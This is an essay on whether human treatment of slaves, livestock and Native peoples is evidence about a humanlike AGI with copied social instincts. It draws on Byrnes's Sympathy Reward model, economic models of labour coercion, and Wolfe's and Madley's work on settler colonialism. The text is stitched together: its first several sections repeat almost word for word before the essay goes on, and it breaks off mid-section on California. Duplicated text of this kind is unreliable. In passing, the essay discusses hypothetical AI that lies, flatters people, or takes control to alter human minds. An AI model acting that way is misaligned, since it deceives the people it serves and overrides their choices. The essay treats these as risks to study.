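# Human treatment of animals and the powerless as evidence about humanlike AGI

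## The argument and the machine it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that could do nearly any intellectual work that people do, from inventing technology to running a company. One proposal for making such a machine safe is to give it human social instincts, the innate drives behind compassion, spite, pride, shame and the wish for approval. Its designers would keep the kinder drives and hope that the machine came to care about people as people sometimes care about each other. A humanlike AGI is one whose motives develop from copies of these instincts. Nobody has built one. Today's language models, which learn mainly by predicting human writing, are a different kind of system.

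Human history is an obvious place to look for evidence about how a humanlike AGI would behave, because people have had these drives all along and have often held great power over others. The evidence is mixed. People enslaved other people by the million and farm animals by the billion, and people also ended legal slavery and raise helpless infants. The pessimistic reading runs like this:

1. Humans have social instincts, including one that makes the suffering of others unpleasant.
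2. Humans with great power over others have often treated them terribly all the same.
3. A humanlike AGI would have similar instincts and far more power.
4. So those instincts alone are weak grounds for trusting it.

The hopeful reading starts from the same place:

1. Humans have social instincts, including one that makes the suffering of others unpleasant.
2. Humans with great power over others have often cared for them, freed them, or risked death to rescue them.
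3. A humanlike AGI would have similar instincts, and its designers could strengthen the kind ones and weaken the cruel ones.
4. So those instincts are some grounds for trusting it.

Both arguments could be right, since grounds can be weak and still count. The important disagreement is about when powerful people behave well or badly, and which of those situations a machine would be in.

### Two ways to give a machine its goals

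Much of the thinking about humanlike AGI comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute. He works on what he calls brain-like AGI, which runs learning and motivation algorithms similar to those of the human brain, with or without human social drives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes it as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out, receives a score from a piece of code called the reward function, and comes to want whatever tends to precede a high score. Byrnes thinks the human brain also has a reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and indirectly gives rise to friendship and conscience. The programmers of a brain-like AGI could write any reward function they liked. Byrnes assumes that their early attempts would produce a "ruthless sociopath AI", indifferent to human welfare and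 willing to lie.

Byrnes sees two broad ways to do better. In the first, designers choose what the machine should want, such as to design a better solar cell without disastrous side effects or to do whatever its user asks, and train it to want that. In the second, designers work out which innate drives lead people to behave altruistically, build an edited version of those drives into the machine, and let its goals form through experience. They would not know in advance exactly what it would want, so their confidence would rest on the process that formed its goals. The two approaches can be combined, though he is currently much more pessimistic about the first.

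The human record matters mainly for the approach that copies instincts. If engineers built a machine that wanted only a better solar cell, the history of slavery would be little evidence about it, because none of its motives would descend from human ones. For engineers who instead trust the process of goal formation, the record matters because human lives are the only long trial of that process anyone has. Byrnes bases his own case for optimism on humans. He reasons that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently humanlike AGIs probably can too, and if humans can't, the situation is hopeless anyway. That seems right, but it shows only that such AGIs probably can do these things, not that they will. He adds that some humans are helping while others make things worse, and that somebody needs to find out what separates them.

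Byrnes would leave out of the copy the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights with enemies. A massacre carried out in hatred is therefore weaker evidence about a machine that cannot hate than harm that people do calmly, for convenience, to beings they have nothing against. But Byrnes worries that a machine with no spite might be worse at recognizing spite in people, and he allows that designers may need to leave a little in, perhaps only during training.

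### How sympathy works, and five ways it fails

Byrnes gives the name Sympathy Reward to a hypothesized brain signal that makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad. He describes the proposed mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Crude detectors in the brainstem respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking, and they switch on a flag that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another person". The brain then stops attending to its own bodily state for a fraction of a second. The mind therefore associates whatever feeling is active at that instant with the other person, and the brain's innate circuitry treats it as a reading of how that person feels. What happens next depends on whether the brain marks the person as friend or enemy, and on a jolt of arousal that tracks how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them. Learned associations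 can set off the same process when the other person is absent, which is why people can grieve over bad news from far away.

Byrnes describes this in words and diagrams, but a rough formula is a convenient shorthand:

*reward ≈ person flag × friend-or-enemy setting × importance × how the other seems to feel*

The flag is zero or one, importance is a positive number, and the friend-or-enemy setting and the apparent feeling can each be positive or negative. If a friend is in pain, the product is negative and the observer feels bad, but if an enemy is in pain, the two negatives multiply to a positive and the observer feels good.

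In *Social drives 1* (2025) Byrnes lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward fails to respond to real suffering, and gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of the result. In terms of the formula they are:

- **The victim gets no attention.** The observer is not thinking about the victim, so the flag stays at zero.
- **The observer does not see a person.** The observer looks at the victim but attends to a deformity instead of the face, or has a gut sense of the victim as an automaton, and the flag again stays at zero.
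- **The victim seems to be an enemy.** The friend-or-enemy setting turns negative and the suffering becomes welcome.
- **The victim seems unimportant.** The sympathy is real but faint.
- **The victim seems to be doing well.** The observer has the victim's feelings wrong, and may even take pleasure in them.

Byrnes illustrates the effect of importance with a neighbour and a boss. A person may feel equally warm towards both but react more strongly to the boss's moods, because more depends on them. If the brain sets the strength of sympathy this way, the powerless would be at a disadvantage, since someone who can neither help nor harm the observer tends to seem unimportant. People could then treat such a victim badly without any hostility.

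These failures would be less worrying if they were simple mistakes that better information might correct, but Byrnes thinks people also have a motive to make them. Sympathizing with a suffering person hurts, and people can stop the hurt either by relieving the suffering or by ceasing to sympathize. The easiest way to cease sympathizing is to look away. The other ways involve motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner would like to be true. People can persuade themselves that the victim deserves to suffer, is hardly a person, doesn't matter much, or is quite content. Presumably the motive is strongest when people would lose a lot by relieving the suffering, as anyone who lives off the victim's labour would.

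On this view, it is surprising that people ever keep looking at a friend in pain. Byrnes suggests several reasons why they do: anxiety draws their attention back to the problem, they love each other and like company, and they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate. An engineer who only increased the strength of Sympathy Reward in a machine would therefore strengthen both its motive to help and its motive to look away.

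All this is one researcher's hypothesis. Byrnes has also published the neuroscience as a single-author preprint, and its third version is from May 2026. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he writes that his confidence falls as the article goes on and that the parts about particular social instincts are speculative and "oversimplified at best". He does not know where in the brain the friend-or-enemy neurons are. In an earlier essay, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he aimed only to indicate the kind of algorithm researchers should look for.

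A deeper difficulty is that the theory is too flexible to predict very much yet. When a reader of *Social drives 1* remarked that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went along, Byrnes acknowledged the risk of "post-hoc storytelling". He also doubted that psychology experiments could settle much, because he could imagine explaining any result. The list of five failures is easier to test than the underlying circuit, because historians and psychologists can check whether people stop noticing victims, or come to think of them as contented, without taking a view on the hypothalamus.

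### Approval

Byrnes pairs sympathy with a second hypothesized signal, Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when others think well of them and bad when others think ill of them. He believes it comes from the same circuit as sympathy, when the other person is thinking about oneself, as when two people's eyes meet. He thinks it produces pride, a stable self-image and the habit of following norms. He also thinks a machine would need it, because a powerful machine with sympathy alone would aim only at pleasant feelings and might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward would instead push it towards respecting what people actually want.

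The desire for approval is mixed evidence about the treatment of the powerless. Wanting approval may be what keeps a person looking at suffering when looking away would be easier. But people mostly want approval from those they admire, and a planter among planters could presumably have plenty of it while owning slaves. Byrnes has argued both sides of whether the desire for approval would still restrain a machine that nobody could catch. In the discussion under *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he said he was not presenting an AGI with Approval Reward as definitely a great plan.

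### Why not just make it care about humans?

A quick objection to the whole inquiry is that if designers can make an AI care about suffering, they can surely make it care about humans, and then it doesn't matter how humans treat cows.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes answers that he does not know how to give a brain-like AGI a motive that is a complicated aim stated in ordinary language. He has some idea how to give it motives aimed at simple concepts, concrete things, things the training process can check immediately, and people's feelings. "Care about humans" is none of the first three, and the nearest substitutes go wrong. A machine that wants people to be pleased with its answers right away will tend to flatter them, and one that wants them to be pleased in the long run has a reason to take control and alter their minds. So the objection assumes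 that someone has already solved the hard part of specifying goals.

A more modest option for designers who copy instincts is to choose what triggers the machine's person detectors. Byrnes suggests using human faces and speech, so that the machine cares specifically about people and treats animals well to the extent that people want it to. I think the objection has some force here, because such a machine would relate to humans differently from how humans relate to chickens.

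## The argument and the machine it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that could do almost any intellectual work that people do, from inventing technology to running a company. One proposal for making such a machine safe is to give it human social instincts, the innate drives behind compassion, spite, pride, shame and the wish for approval. The designers would keep the kinder drives and hope the machine came to care about people as people sometimes care about each other. A humanlike AGI, in this sense, is one whose motives develop from copies of human social drives. Nobody has built one, and today's language models, which learn mainly by predicting human writing, are a different kind of system.

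Human history is an obvious place to look for evidence about how a humanlike AGI would behave, because people have had these drives all along and have often held great power over others. The evidence is mixed. People enslaved other people by the million and farm animals by the billion, and people also abolished slavery and raise helpless infants. The pessimistic reading runs like this:

1. Humans have social instincts, including one that makes the suffering of others unpleasant.
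2. Humans with great power over others have often treated them terribly all the same.
3. A humanlike AGI would have similar instincts and far more power.
4. So those instincts alone are weak grounds for trusting it.

The hopeful reading starts from the same place:

1. Humans have social instincts, including one that makes the suffering of others unpleasant.
2. Humans with power over others have often cared for them or freed them, and some have risked death to rescue strangers.
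3. A humanlike AGI would have similar instincts, and its designers could strengthen the kind ones and weaken the cruel ones.
4. So those instincts are some grounds for trusting it.

Both arguments could be right, because grounds can be weak and still count for something. The important disagreement is about when powerful people behave well or badly, and which of those situations a machine would be in.

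### Two ways to give a machine its goals

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has done much of the thinking about humanlike AGI. He works on what he calls brain-like AGI, which would run learning and motivation algorithms similar to the human brain's, with or without human social drives. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes it as a form of reinforcement learning. The system tries things out, receives a score from a piece of code called the reward function, and comes to want whatever tends to precede a high score. On his account, the human brain also has a reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and which gives rise to compassion and conscience less directly. Programmers could give a brain-like AGI any reward function they liked. Byrnes assumes that the first such machines would be "ruthless sociopath"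 AIs, indifferent to human welfare and willing to lie.

Byrnes sees two broad ways to do better. In the first, designers specify the machine's goals, such as designing a better solar cell without disastrous side effects or doing whatever its user asks, and set up the training to produce them. In the second, designers work out which innate drives lead people to behave altruistically, install an edited version of those drives, and let the machine's goals form through experience. They would trust the process that formed the goals without knowing in advance exactly what the machine would want. Designers could combine the two approaches, though he is currently much more pessimistic about specifying goals directly.

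The human record matters mainly for the approach that copies instincts. If engineers built a machine that wanted a better solar cell and nothing else, the history of slavery would be poor evidence about it, because none of its motives would come from human ones. The record matters more to engineers who trust the process of goal formation, since human lives are the only long trial of that process anyone has. Byrnes bases his case for optimism on humans too. He reasons that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently humanlike AGIs probably can as well, and if humans can't, the situation is hopeless anyway. That seems right, but it only shows that such AGIs probably can help, not that they will. He adds that some humans are helping while others make things worse, and that somebody needs to find out what separates them.

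Byrnes would also leave out of the copy the drives that make people pick fights with enemies and enjoy seeing them suffer. A massacre carried out in hatred is therefore weaker evidence about a machine that cannot hate than harm people do calmly, for convenience, to beings they have nothing against. But Byrnes worries that a machine without some major human emotion might be less able to read people's feelings, and he allows that designers may need to leave in a little spite, perhaps only during training.

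### How sympathy works, and five ways it fails

Byrnes uses the term Sympathy Reward for a hypothesized brain signal that makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad. He describes the proposed mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Crude detectors in the brainstem respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking, and turn on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". The brain then stops attending to its own bodily state for a fraction of a second, so any feeling active at that moment is one it associates with the other person. Innate circuitry treats that feeling as a reading of how the person feels. What happens next depends on whether the brain marks the person as a friend or an enemy, and on a jolt of arousal that tracks how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them. Learned associations can start the same process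 when the person is absent, which is why bad news about a friend far away can hurt.

Byrnes describes this in words and diagrams, but a rough formula is a convenient shorthand:

*reward ≈ person flag × friend-or-enemy setting × importance × how the other seems to feel*

The flag is zero or one, the friend-or-enemy setting and the apparent feeling can each be positive or negative, and importance is a positive number. If a friend is in pain, the product is negative and the observer feels bad. If an enemy is in pain, the two negatives make the product positive and the observer feels good.

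In *Social drives 1* (2025) Byrnes lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward fails to respond to real suffering, and he gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of the result. In terms of the formula they are:

- The observer is not thinking about the victim at all, so the flag stays at zero.
- The observer does not see a person. He attends to a deformity instead of the face, or has a gut sense of the victim as an automaton, and again the flag stays at zero.
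- The victim seems to be an enemy. The friend-or-enemy setting turns negative and the suffering becomes welcome.
- The victim seems unimportant, so the sympathy is real but faint.
- The victim seems to be doing well. The observer has the victim's feelings wrong, and may even take pleasure in them.

Unimportance is especially relevant to how people treat the powerless. Byrnes gives the example of a neighbour and a boss. A person may feel warmly towards both and still react more strongly to the boss's moods, because those moods matter more to the person's own life. If the brain adjusts the strength of sympathy in this way, the powerless are at a disadvantage, since someone who can neither help nor harm the observer will tend to seem unimportant. People could treat such a victim badly without feeling any hostility.

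Byrnes thinks people also have a motive for these failures, which makes them more worrying than simple mistakes that better information might correct. Sympathizing with someone who is suffering hurts, and people can stop the hurt by relieving the suffering or by no longer sympathizing. The easiest way to stop sympathizing is to look away. People also use motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered towards a conclusion they would like to be true, to persuade themselves that the victim is an enemy, is hardly a person, doesn't matter much, or is quite content. The temptation to stop sympathizing is presumably strongest when relieving the suffering would require a large sacrifice, as it would for anyone who lives off the victim's labour.

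On this view, it is surprising that people ever keep looking at a friend in pain. Byrnes suggests several reasons why they do: anxiety pulls their attention back to the problem, they love each other and like company, and they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate. An engineer who simply increased the strength of Sympathy Reward in a machine would therefore strengthen both the motive to help and the motive to look away.

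All this is one researcher's hypothesis. In the 2024 text of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes writes that he becomes less confident as the article goes on and that his examples of particular social instincts are speculative and "oversimplified at best". He does not know where in the brain the friend-or-enemy neurons are. He has since released the neuroscience as a single-author preprint with the same title (2026), now in its third version. In an earlier essay, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he meant only to indicate the kind of algorithm that researchers should look for.

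A deeper problem is that the theory is too flexible to predict very much yet. When a reader of *Social drives 1* remarked that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went along, Byrnes acknowledged the risk of "post-hoc storytelling". He also doubted that psychology experiments could settle much, because he could imagine explaining the result whichever way it came out. The list of five failures is easier to test than the underlying circuit, because historians and psychologists can check whether people stop noticing victims, or come to think of them as contented, without taking a view on the hypothalamus.

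### Approval

Byrnes pairs sympathy with another hypothesized signal, Approval Reward, which makes it feel good to be thought well of and bad to be thought ill of. He believes it comes from the same circuit, specifically when the other person is thinking about oneself, as when two people make eye contact. He thinks it produces pride, a strong self-image and the habit of following norms. He thinks a machine would need it too, because one with sympathy alone would aim only to give people pleasant feelings, and might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward would push it towards respecting what people actually prefer.

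The desire for approval can help or hurt the powerless. It may keep a person looking at suffering when looking away would be easier. But people mostly want approval from those they like and admire, and a slave-owning planter could presumably get plenty of it from other planters. Byrnes has argued both sides of whether the desire for approval would still restrain a machine that nobody could catch. In the discussion under *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he said he was not presenting an AGI with Approval Reward as definitely a great plan.

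### Why not just make it care about humans?

A quick objection to the whole inquiry is that if designers can make an AI care about suffering, they can surely make it care about humans, and then it doesn't matter how humans treat cows.

This objection assumes that someone has already solved the hard part of specifying goals. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he does not know how to take a complicated aim stated in ordinary language and make it the driving motive of a brain-like AGI. He has some idea how to make the AGI care about simple concepts, concrete things, things that the training process can check immediately, and people's feelings. Caring about humans in the full sense, which includes their freedom to run their own lives, fits none of these categories, and the nearest substitutes go wrong. A machine that wants people to be pleased with its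 answers right away will tend to tell them what they want to hear. If it wants them to be pleased in the long run, it has a reason to take control and alter their minds.

A more modest option for designers who copy instincts is to choose what the person detectors respond to. Byrnes leans towards human faces and speech, so that the machine cares specifically about people and treats animals well to the extent that people want it to. The objection has some force here, because such a machine would not relate to humans quite as humans relate to chickens. Slavery is the harder case. Slaveholders saw enslaved people's faces and heard their voices every day. If Byrnes is right about the detectors, they had every opportunity to respond, and sympathy failed anyway. Byrnes himself says that people constantly decide, below the level of awareness, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, and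 that they lean towards whichever feels better, a choice that would remain even if the detectors were aimed at humans.

### What one can infer from the record

Someone who reads history for evidence about humanlike AGI might ask what humans can do, how often they do it, or under what conditions. The evidence is better for some of these questions than for others.

One well-documented case is enough to show that humans can do something. Slavery proves that beings with a full set of human social instincts can keep others as property for generations, and the people who hid strangers from killers prove that such beings can also risk everything for someone who has no claim on them. Together, these cases show that social instincts don't guarantee kindness and power doesn't guarantee cruelty, but they leave open every possibility in between.

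Frequency is much harder to use as evidence because it depends on what one counts. Humans look gentle if one counts daily acts of care in households with a baby, but not if one counts animals killed for food. Even a perfect tally would apply only to a machine within the normal range of human variation, and Byrnes expects a humanlike AGI to fall well outside it. It would probably not grow up in a human body in a human community, its instincts would be an imperfect copy of human ones, and it might have many times more neurons than a human brain can hold.

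The conditions under which people exploit others or hold back are more promising. If people tend to exploit others when they need labour, or hold back when the other side can retaliate, one can ask whether a machine would need labour or fear retaliation. Byrnes makes a similar point about safety arguments. If an AGI matched humans in every respect, observers could infer its behaviour directly from human behaviour. Since it won't, they have to understand how instincts and life experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and he says the textbook on that subject has yet to be written.

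The record also reflects the conduct of institutions, which can behave worse or better than their members. A slave trade needed captains, insurers, lawmakers and buyers, most of whom did a small part of the work and many of whom never saw a captive, so its cruelty does not measure any one person's sympathy. Conversely, a law can restrain an owner who would otherwise use the whip. It is therefore risky to infer an individual's instincts from an institution's conduct. This matters here because an AGI might act as a single agent.

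Byrnes discusses this difference in an imagined dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist points out that human culture has drifted over time by following local incentives, with little forethought. The optimist replies that nobody is in charge of how culture develops, whereas a single superintelligent machine could notice where its conduct was leading and object. That is a fair reason not to treat every historical drift into cruelty as a forecast of how AGI would behave. But a single agent would also lack the minorities who, in human societies, have told the majority it was wrong. And if many AGIs were competing, the comparison with human institutions would become closer again. Byrnes expects that competition would then pressure people to replace generous machines with selfish ones.

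## Labour, meat and land as motives for exploitation and conquest

Few slaveholders, livestock farmers or settlers set out to cause suffering for its own sake. They wanted cheap labour, cheap meat or land, and they hurt others in getting it. Their aim strongly affected how they treated the weaker party. People who want someone's labour or body have a reason to keep that someone alive and under control (exploitation), while people who want the land someone lives on have a reason to drive the occupant off or kill them (displacement). A society can do both at once, and some have done both on the same land.

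### The Atlantic slave trade

About 12.5 million captives left Africa for the Americas and about 10.7 million came ashore, according to estimates from SlaveVoyages, a public database of slaving voyages. Nearly 15 per cent were lost on the way. The database covers some 36,000 voyages. An average ship set out with 304 captives, which implies a total of about 41,000 voyages, so records survive for most of the trade. Misevich, Domingues and colleagues (2017) point out that four enslaved Africans crossed the Atlantic for every European before 1820.

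Planters in the Americas bought enslaved people mainly to work the land. But landowners in many other times and places have hired workers or rented their land to tenants. Why did these planters use force instead?

### Why plentiful land can lead to slavery

Evsey Domar, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed an answer in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), published in final form as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). For his purpose, he treated slavery as interchangeable with serfdom, in which the law ties peasants to an estate or its lord.

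He started with Russia. From the late fifteenth century the rulers in Moscow fought long wars and could not pay for their armies out of taxes, so they gave soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants on it. But Russian conquests kept opening up new land, and peasants left for it. Landowners competed for the workers who remained. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and Russian peasants, who had been free in 1550, were serfs by 1650.

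Domar generalized this, arguing that free land, free labourers and a class of landowners who do not work can never all exist together, though any two of them can. Free land here means land so plentiful that anyone can start a farm.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose land is free and a worker can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on his own plot. He won't work for a landowner for less than 100 sacks, because he can grow that much himself. A landowner who pays him 100 sacks has nothing left, so nobody can live by owning land.

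Now suppose the landowner can use force. He spends 40 sacks keeping the worker alive and 20 on guards, and keeps the other 40. If the worker resents his position and produces only 80 sacks, the owner still has 20 that he could never have earned by hiring.

If the population grows until people have taken all the good land, those without land may be poor enough to work for 45 sacks a year. Feeding and guarding a slave takes 60, and he works less well, so the owner gains by freeing him and hiring someone. Domar thought this was the surest way for slavery to end in a traditional society without technical progress.

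He also gave a condition for when an owner would free his slaves:

*P*<sub>f</sub> − *P*<sub>s</sub> > *W*<sub>f</sub> − *W*<sub>s</sub>

*P* is what a worker produces and *W* is what the worker costs, with *f* for free and *s* for slave. While land is plentiful in the example, a free worker produces 20 sacks more than a slave but costs 40 more, so the owner keeps the slave. The country loses those 20 sacks of grain each year. Domar therefore doubted that slavery would die out merely because free people work better. Technical progress raises what free workers produce, but it also tends to raise their wages. Sometimes it makes slaves more profitable, as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separated cotton fibre from seed, did in the American South.

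Domar acknowledged a large gap in the hypothesis. Plentiful land gives landowners a motive for coercion, but they also need a government willing to enforce it. The northern United States had plenty of land but became a country of family farms. Russian rulers extended serfdom to Ukraine in the eighteenth century, even though free land was no longer available there. Domar took the government's choices as given and asked historians and political scientists to help explain them.

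The Black Death is harder for Domar to explain. The plague killed so many people in fourteenth-century Europe that land became plentiful again, yet serfdom did not return in England. Domar suggested that landowners were too divided to push the government into restoring it, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* summarizes the objections of other historians, who argued that the scarcity of labour had helped peasants because they could leave for holdings the dead had left vacant.

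### Force and the chance to leave

Labour scarcity therefore seems both to encourage coercion, by making each worker more valuable to a master, and to discourage it, by giving workers better options elsewhere. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models both effects mathematically.

An employer in the model first chooses how much to spend on force. The economists call this "guns", but it also includes guards, friendly courts and confiscated papers. He then offers the worker terms. A worker who refuses and escapes gets *ū*, the value of the best alternative, minus *g*, the harm the employer can inflict as the worker leaves. The employer only has to make staying slightly better than *ū* − *g*, so each unit of force lets him offer one unit less.

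If the worker accepts, the worker decides how hard to work, and harder work makes a good harvest more likely. The employer pays a wage when the harvest is good and can punish when it is bad. His best level of force satisfies

*η* χ′(*g*) = *a*

where *a* is the probability of a good harvest, and the left-hand side is the cost of a little more force. Suppose that extra force lets him cut the wage for a good harvest by two sacks. If the worker succeeds nine times in ten, the employer saves 1.8 sacks on average, but if the worker succeeds only half the time he saves one. Force is therefore worth more to an employer whose workers work hard, and employers who want a lot of effort buy a lot of force.

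This has three consequences, none of which depends on the employer disliking anyone. A coerced worker is worse off under a more productive employer, because that employer gains more from the worker's effort and so uses more force. The opposite is usually true of free workers. Trade in slaves also makes slaves worse off, since it tends to move them to the most productive owners. And coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker, because force uses up resources and only transfers benefits from one to the other.

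In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a labour shortage has two opposing effects on coercion. Fewer workers produce less grain, so its price rises and the employer gains more from forcing people to work. But wages elsewhere also rise, which makes escape more attractive and coercion less profitable. Whether the shortage increases coercion depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose a worker's full output is worth 100 and a job in town pays 40, a gap of 60. After a plague in a region with strong towns, the output might be worth 120 and the town job might pay 80, so the gap shrinks to 40 and coercion declines. In a region with few towns, the output might be worth 130 and the town job might pay only 50, so the gap grows to 80 and coercion increases.

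Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is roughly what happened in Europe. Peasants in the west could go to towns after the Black Death. When population later fell in eastern Europe, the towns there were few and weak, and western buyers wanted eastern grain. Serfdom became harsher. The explanation is plausible, but the economists fitted it to events that historians already knew. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie tested the idea with data from Bohemia and concluded that economic fundamentals help shape serfdom, though politics and other factors can matter too.

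If being able to leave protects workers, masters have a reason to take that option away, and they can keep doing so after slavery ends. Dippel, Greif and Trefler study 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from emancipation in 1838 until 1913 in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*. In their model, plantation owners lobby the government to evict and jail people who farm small plots without title, to make the alternatives to plantation work less valuable.

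Victims can also make force more expensive by resisting. According to the historian John Harris, captives rebelled on at least a tenth of Atlantic slaving voyages. The revolts rarely succeeded, but they led traders to hire larger crews, and the extra cost reduced the number of voyages. Some scholars estimate that this spared about a million people from the crossing.

### Meat, eggs and price competition

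Farm animals are in a weaker position than any serf in these models. A hen gets no wage, cannot flee to a town and cannot organize a revolt that adds to the farmer's costs. The farmer therefore has to provide only what keeps the hen productive.

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, according to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, including over 70 billion chickens and about 1.5 billion pigs. They probably also kill around a hundred billion farmed fish. The exact number is unknown because governments record fish by weight, so researchers have to divide by a guess at how much each fish weighs.

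The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimates that factory farms hold about three quarters of the farmed land animals alive at any time, and about 99 per cent of those in the United States. For the American figure, it used the agricultural census to count animals on farms large enough to meet the Environmental Protection Agency's definition of a concentrated animal feeding operation. Inferring living conditions from farm size is reasonable for chickens but less reliable for cattle, many of which spend part of their lives on pasture. The global figure is rougher because few countries publish such detailed records.

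Farmers did not need to dislike animals to arrive at this system. Suppose two egg farmers each have a shed that costs $20,000 a year to run, plus $10 a year per hen for feed and replacement. One farmer gives his hens room and the other crowds them, and the crowded hens lay fewer eggs because they are less healthy.

| | Roomy shed | Crowded shed |
|---|---|---|
| Hens | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Eggs per hen each year | 300 | 280 |
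| Total eggs | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| Total cost | $70,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost per egg | 4.7 cents | 4.3 cents |

Each crowded hen does worse, even by the farmer's own measure, but her eggs are cheaper because the cost of the building is spread over twice as many birds. If shops pay 4.5 cents an egg, the farmer with the roomy shed loses $2,500 a year, while his competitor who crowds hens makes $6,000. The kinder farmer can crowd his hens, find customers who will pay extra, or give up. If he gives up, his competitor can supply his customers, and the hens gain nothing unless a law forces every farmer to give them more room.

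A farmer loses money when his animals' suffering lowers output, but he will accept the loss if the cause of the suffering saves him more. He also has no financial reason to prevent suffering that doesn't affect output. Defenders of intensive farming sometimes argue that farmers must be looking after their animals because unhealthy animals are unprofitable, but the profit motive doesn't prevent either kind of suffering.

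The same pressure shapes breeding. Feed is the largest expense in raising chickens for meat, so breeders select birds that turn it into muscle quickly. *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (Martin Zuidhof and colleagues, 2014) compared birds from two old strains and a modern one, all raised on the same feed, so the difference in their growth came from their genes. At eight weeks the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms on average, the 1978 birds 1.8 and the 2005 birds 4.2.

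Such growth strains the birds' legs. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008), in *Leg disorders in broiler chickens*, assessed 51,000 birds on British farms shortly before slaughter. More than a quarter walked poorly and about 3 per cent could hardly walk. A bird that will be killed at six weeks doesn't need legs that would last for years, and slower-growing birds would cost the farmer more per kilogram of meat. Because the harm is built into the bird's body, even gentle handling cannot remove it.

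### Colonizers who wanted labour and settlers who wanted land

In the cases so far, the stronger party gained from keeping the weaker one alive, at least until slaughter. Patrick Wolfe, an Australian historian of colonialism, studied people whose presence was an obstacle to colonizers. His earlier work *Land, Labor, and Difference* compares how colonizers used the land and labour of four peoples, among them African Americans and Aboriginal Australians. In *The Settler Complex*, Wolfe (2013) writes that white settlers in America saw Black people as valuable commodities, while Indians were in the way.

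The difference affected who survived. Slaveholders preserved the people they owned, "carefully—albeit not kindly" in Wolfe's words, and the enslaved population of the United States kept growing after the country stopped importing slaves in 1808. Settlers had no such interest in preserving Indians, and in Wolfe's account they tried to eliminate them by any available means, including killing, removal and assimilation, in which a government absorbs people into the majority until nobody counts as Native any more. In the United States a person with any known Black ancestry counted as Black, while officials used fractions of ancestry to reduce the number of people who counted as Indian.

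Settlers needed workers badly, and Wolfe says that they usually tried to enslave Native people but soon gave up. Imported diseases killed many Native people. Survivors could escape into country they knew, where others would help them, and settlers did not want to depend on a population they were also trying to get rid of. In the terms of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, Native captives had better alternatives than captives shipped in from far away did.

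The supposed laziness of Native people depended on where they were, as one of Wolfe's examples shows. Jean-Baptiste Le Moyne de Bienville, who founded New Orleans, advised the French crown to exchange local Indians for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean. The Indians could hardly run away from an island, and fear of the surrounding Indians would discourage the Africans from running away in Louisiana. Similarly, colonists in Fiji dismissed Fijians as unfit for work, and then others carried them off to Queensland to work on sugar plantations.

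The two patterns also supported each other, because displacement supplied the free land that made slavery profitable. Domar explained slavery in the American South by its vast expanses of "empty fertile land", but much of that land was empty only because the government had removed the people living there. Wolfe cites the historian Ronald Takaki on the removal of some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws from the region, after which slaveholders brought in hundreds of thousands of Black people to grow cotton.

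Wolfe's distinction is too neat as a rule about whole societies. He allows for exceptions himself, including Spanish mines in the Andes and Australian cattle stations, which both ran on Native labour. The distinction works better as a claim about what people wanted from others in a particular place, and what they wanted could change in a few years.

### California, 1846–1873

California changed about as quickly as anywhere. Before the discovery of gold in 1848, perhaps 150,000 Indians lived there alongside some 13,000 or 14,000 non-Indians, and many of the Indians worked for the non-Indians as field hands and cowboys. By 1860 more than 360,000 newcomers had arrived. Employers could now hire immigrants, so they presumably depended less on Indian labour, and the newcomers wanted the rivers, fields and game that Indians lived on.

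The historian Benjamin Madley reconstructed the killing of California Indians that followed. UCLA's *An American Genocide* describes his book of that name as the first to uncover the full extent of the killing. Between 1846 and 1873, California's Indian population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000. Madley counted 370 massacres and estimated that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Indians, and probably more. Indians killed fewer than 1,500 non-Indians over the same years. His main figures also appear in USC Shoah Foundation's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*, a summary of his 2016 lecture.

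The killing escalated after Indians killed two white ranchers in late 1849. In the next few months vigilantes and soldiers killed a thousand Indians or more, perhaps 800 of them in one day at Clear Lake. The authorities arrested eight vigilantes, released them on bail and never tried them. In 1850 the state's first legislature barred Indians from testifying in court, which made it even harder to convict anyone for killing them.

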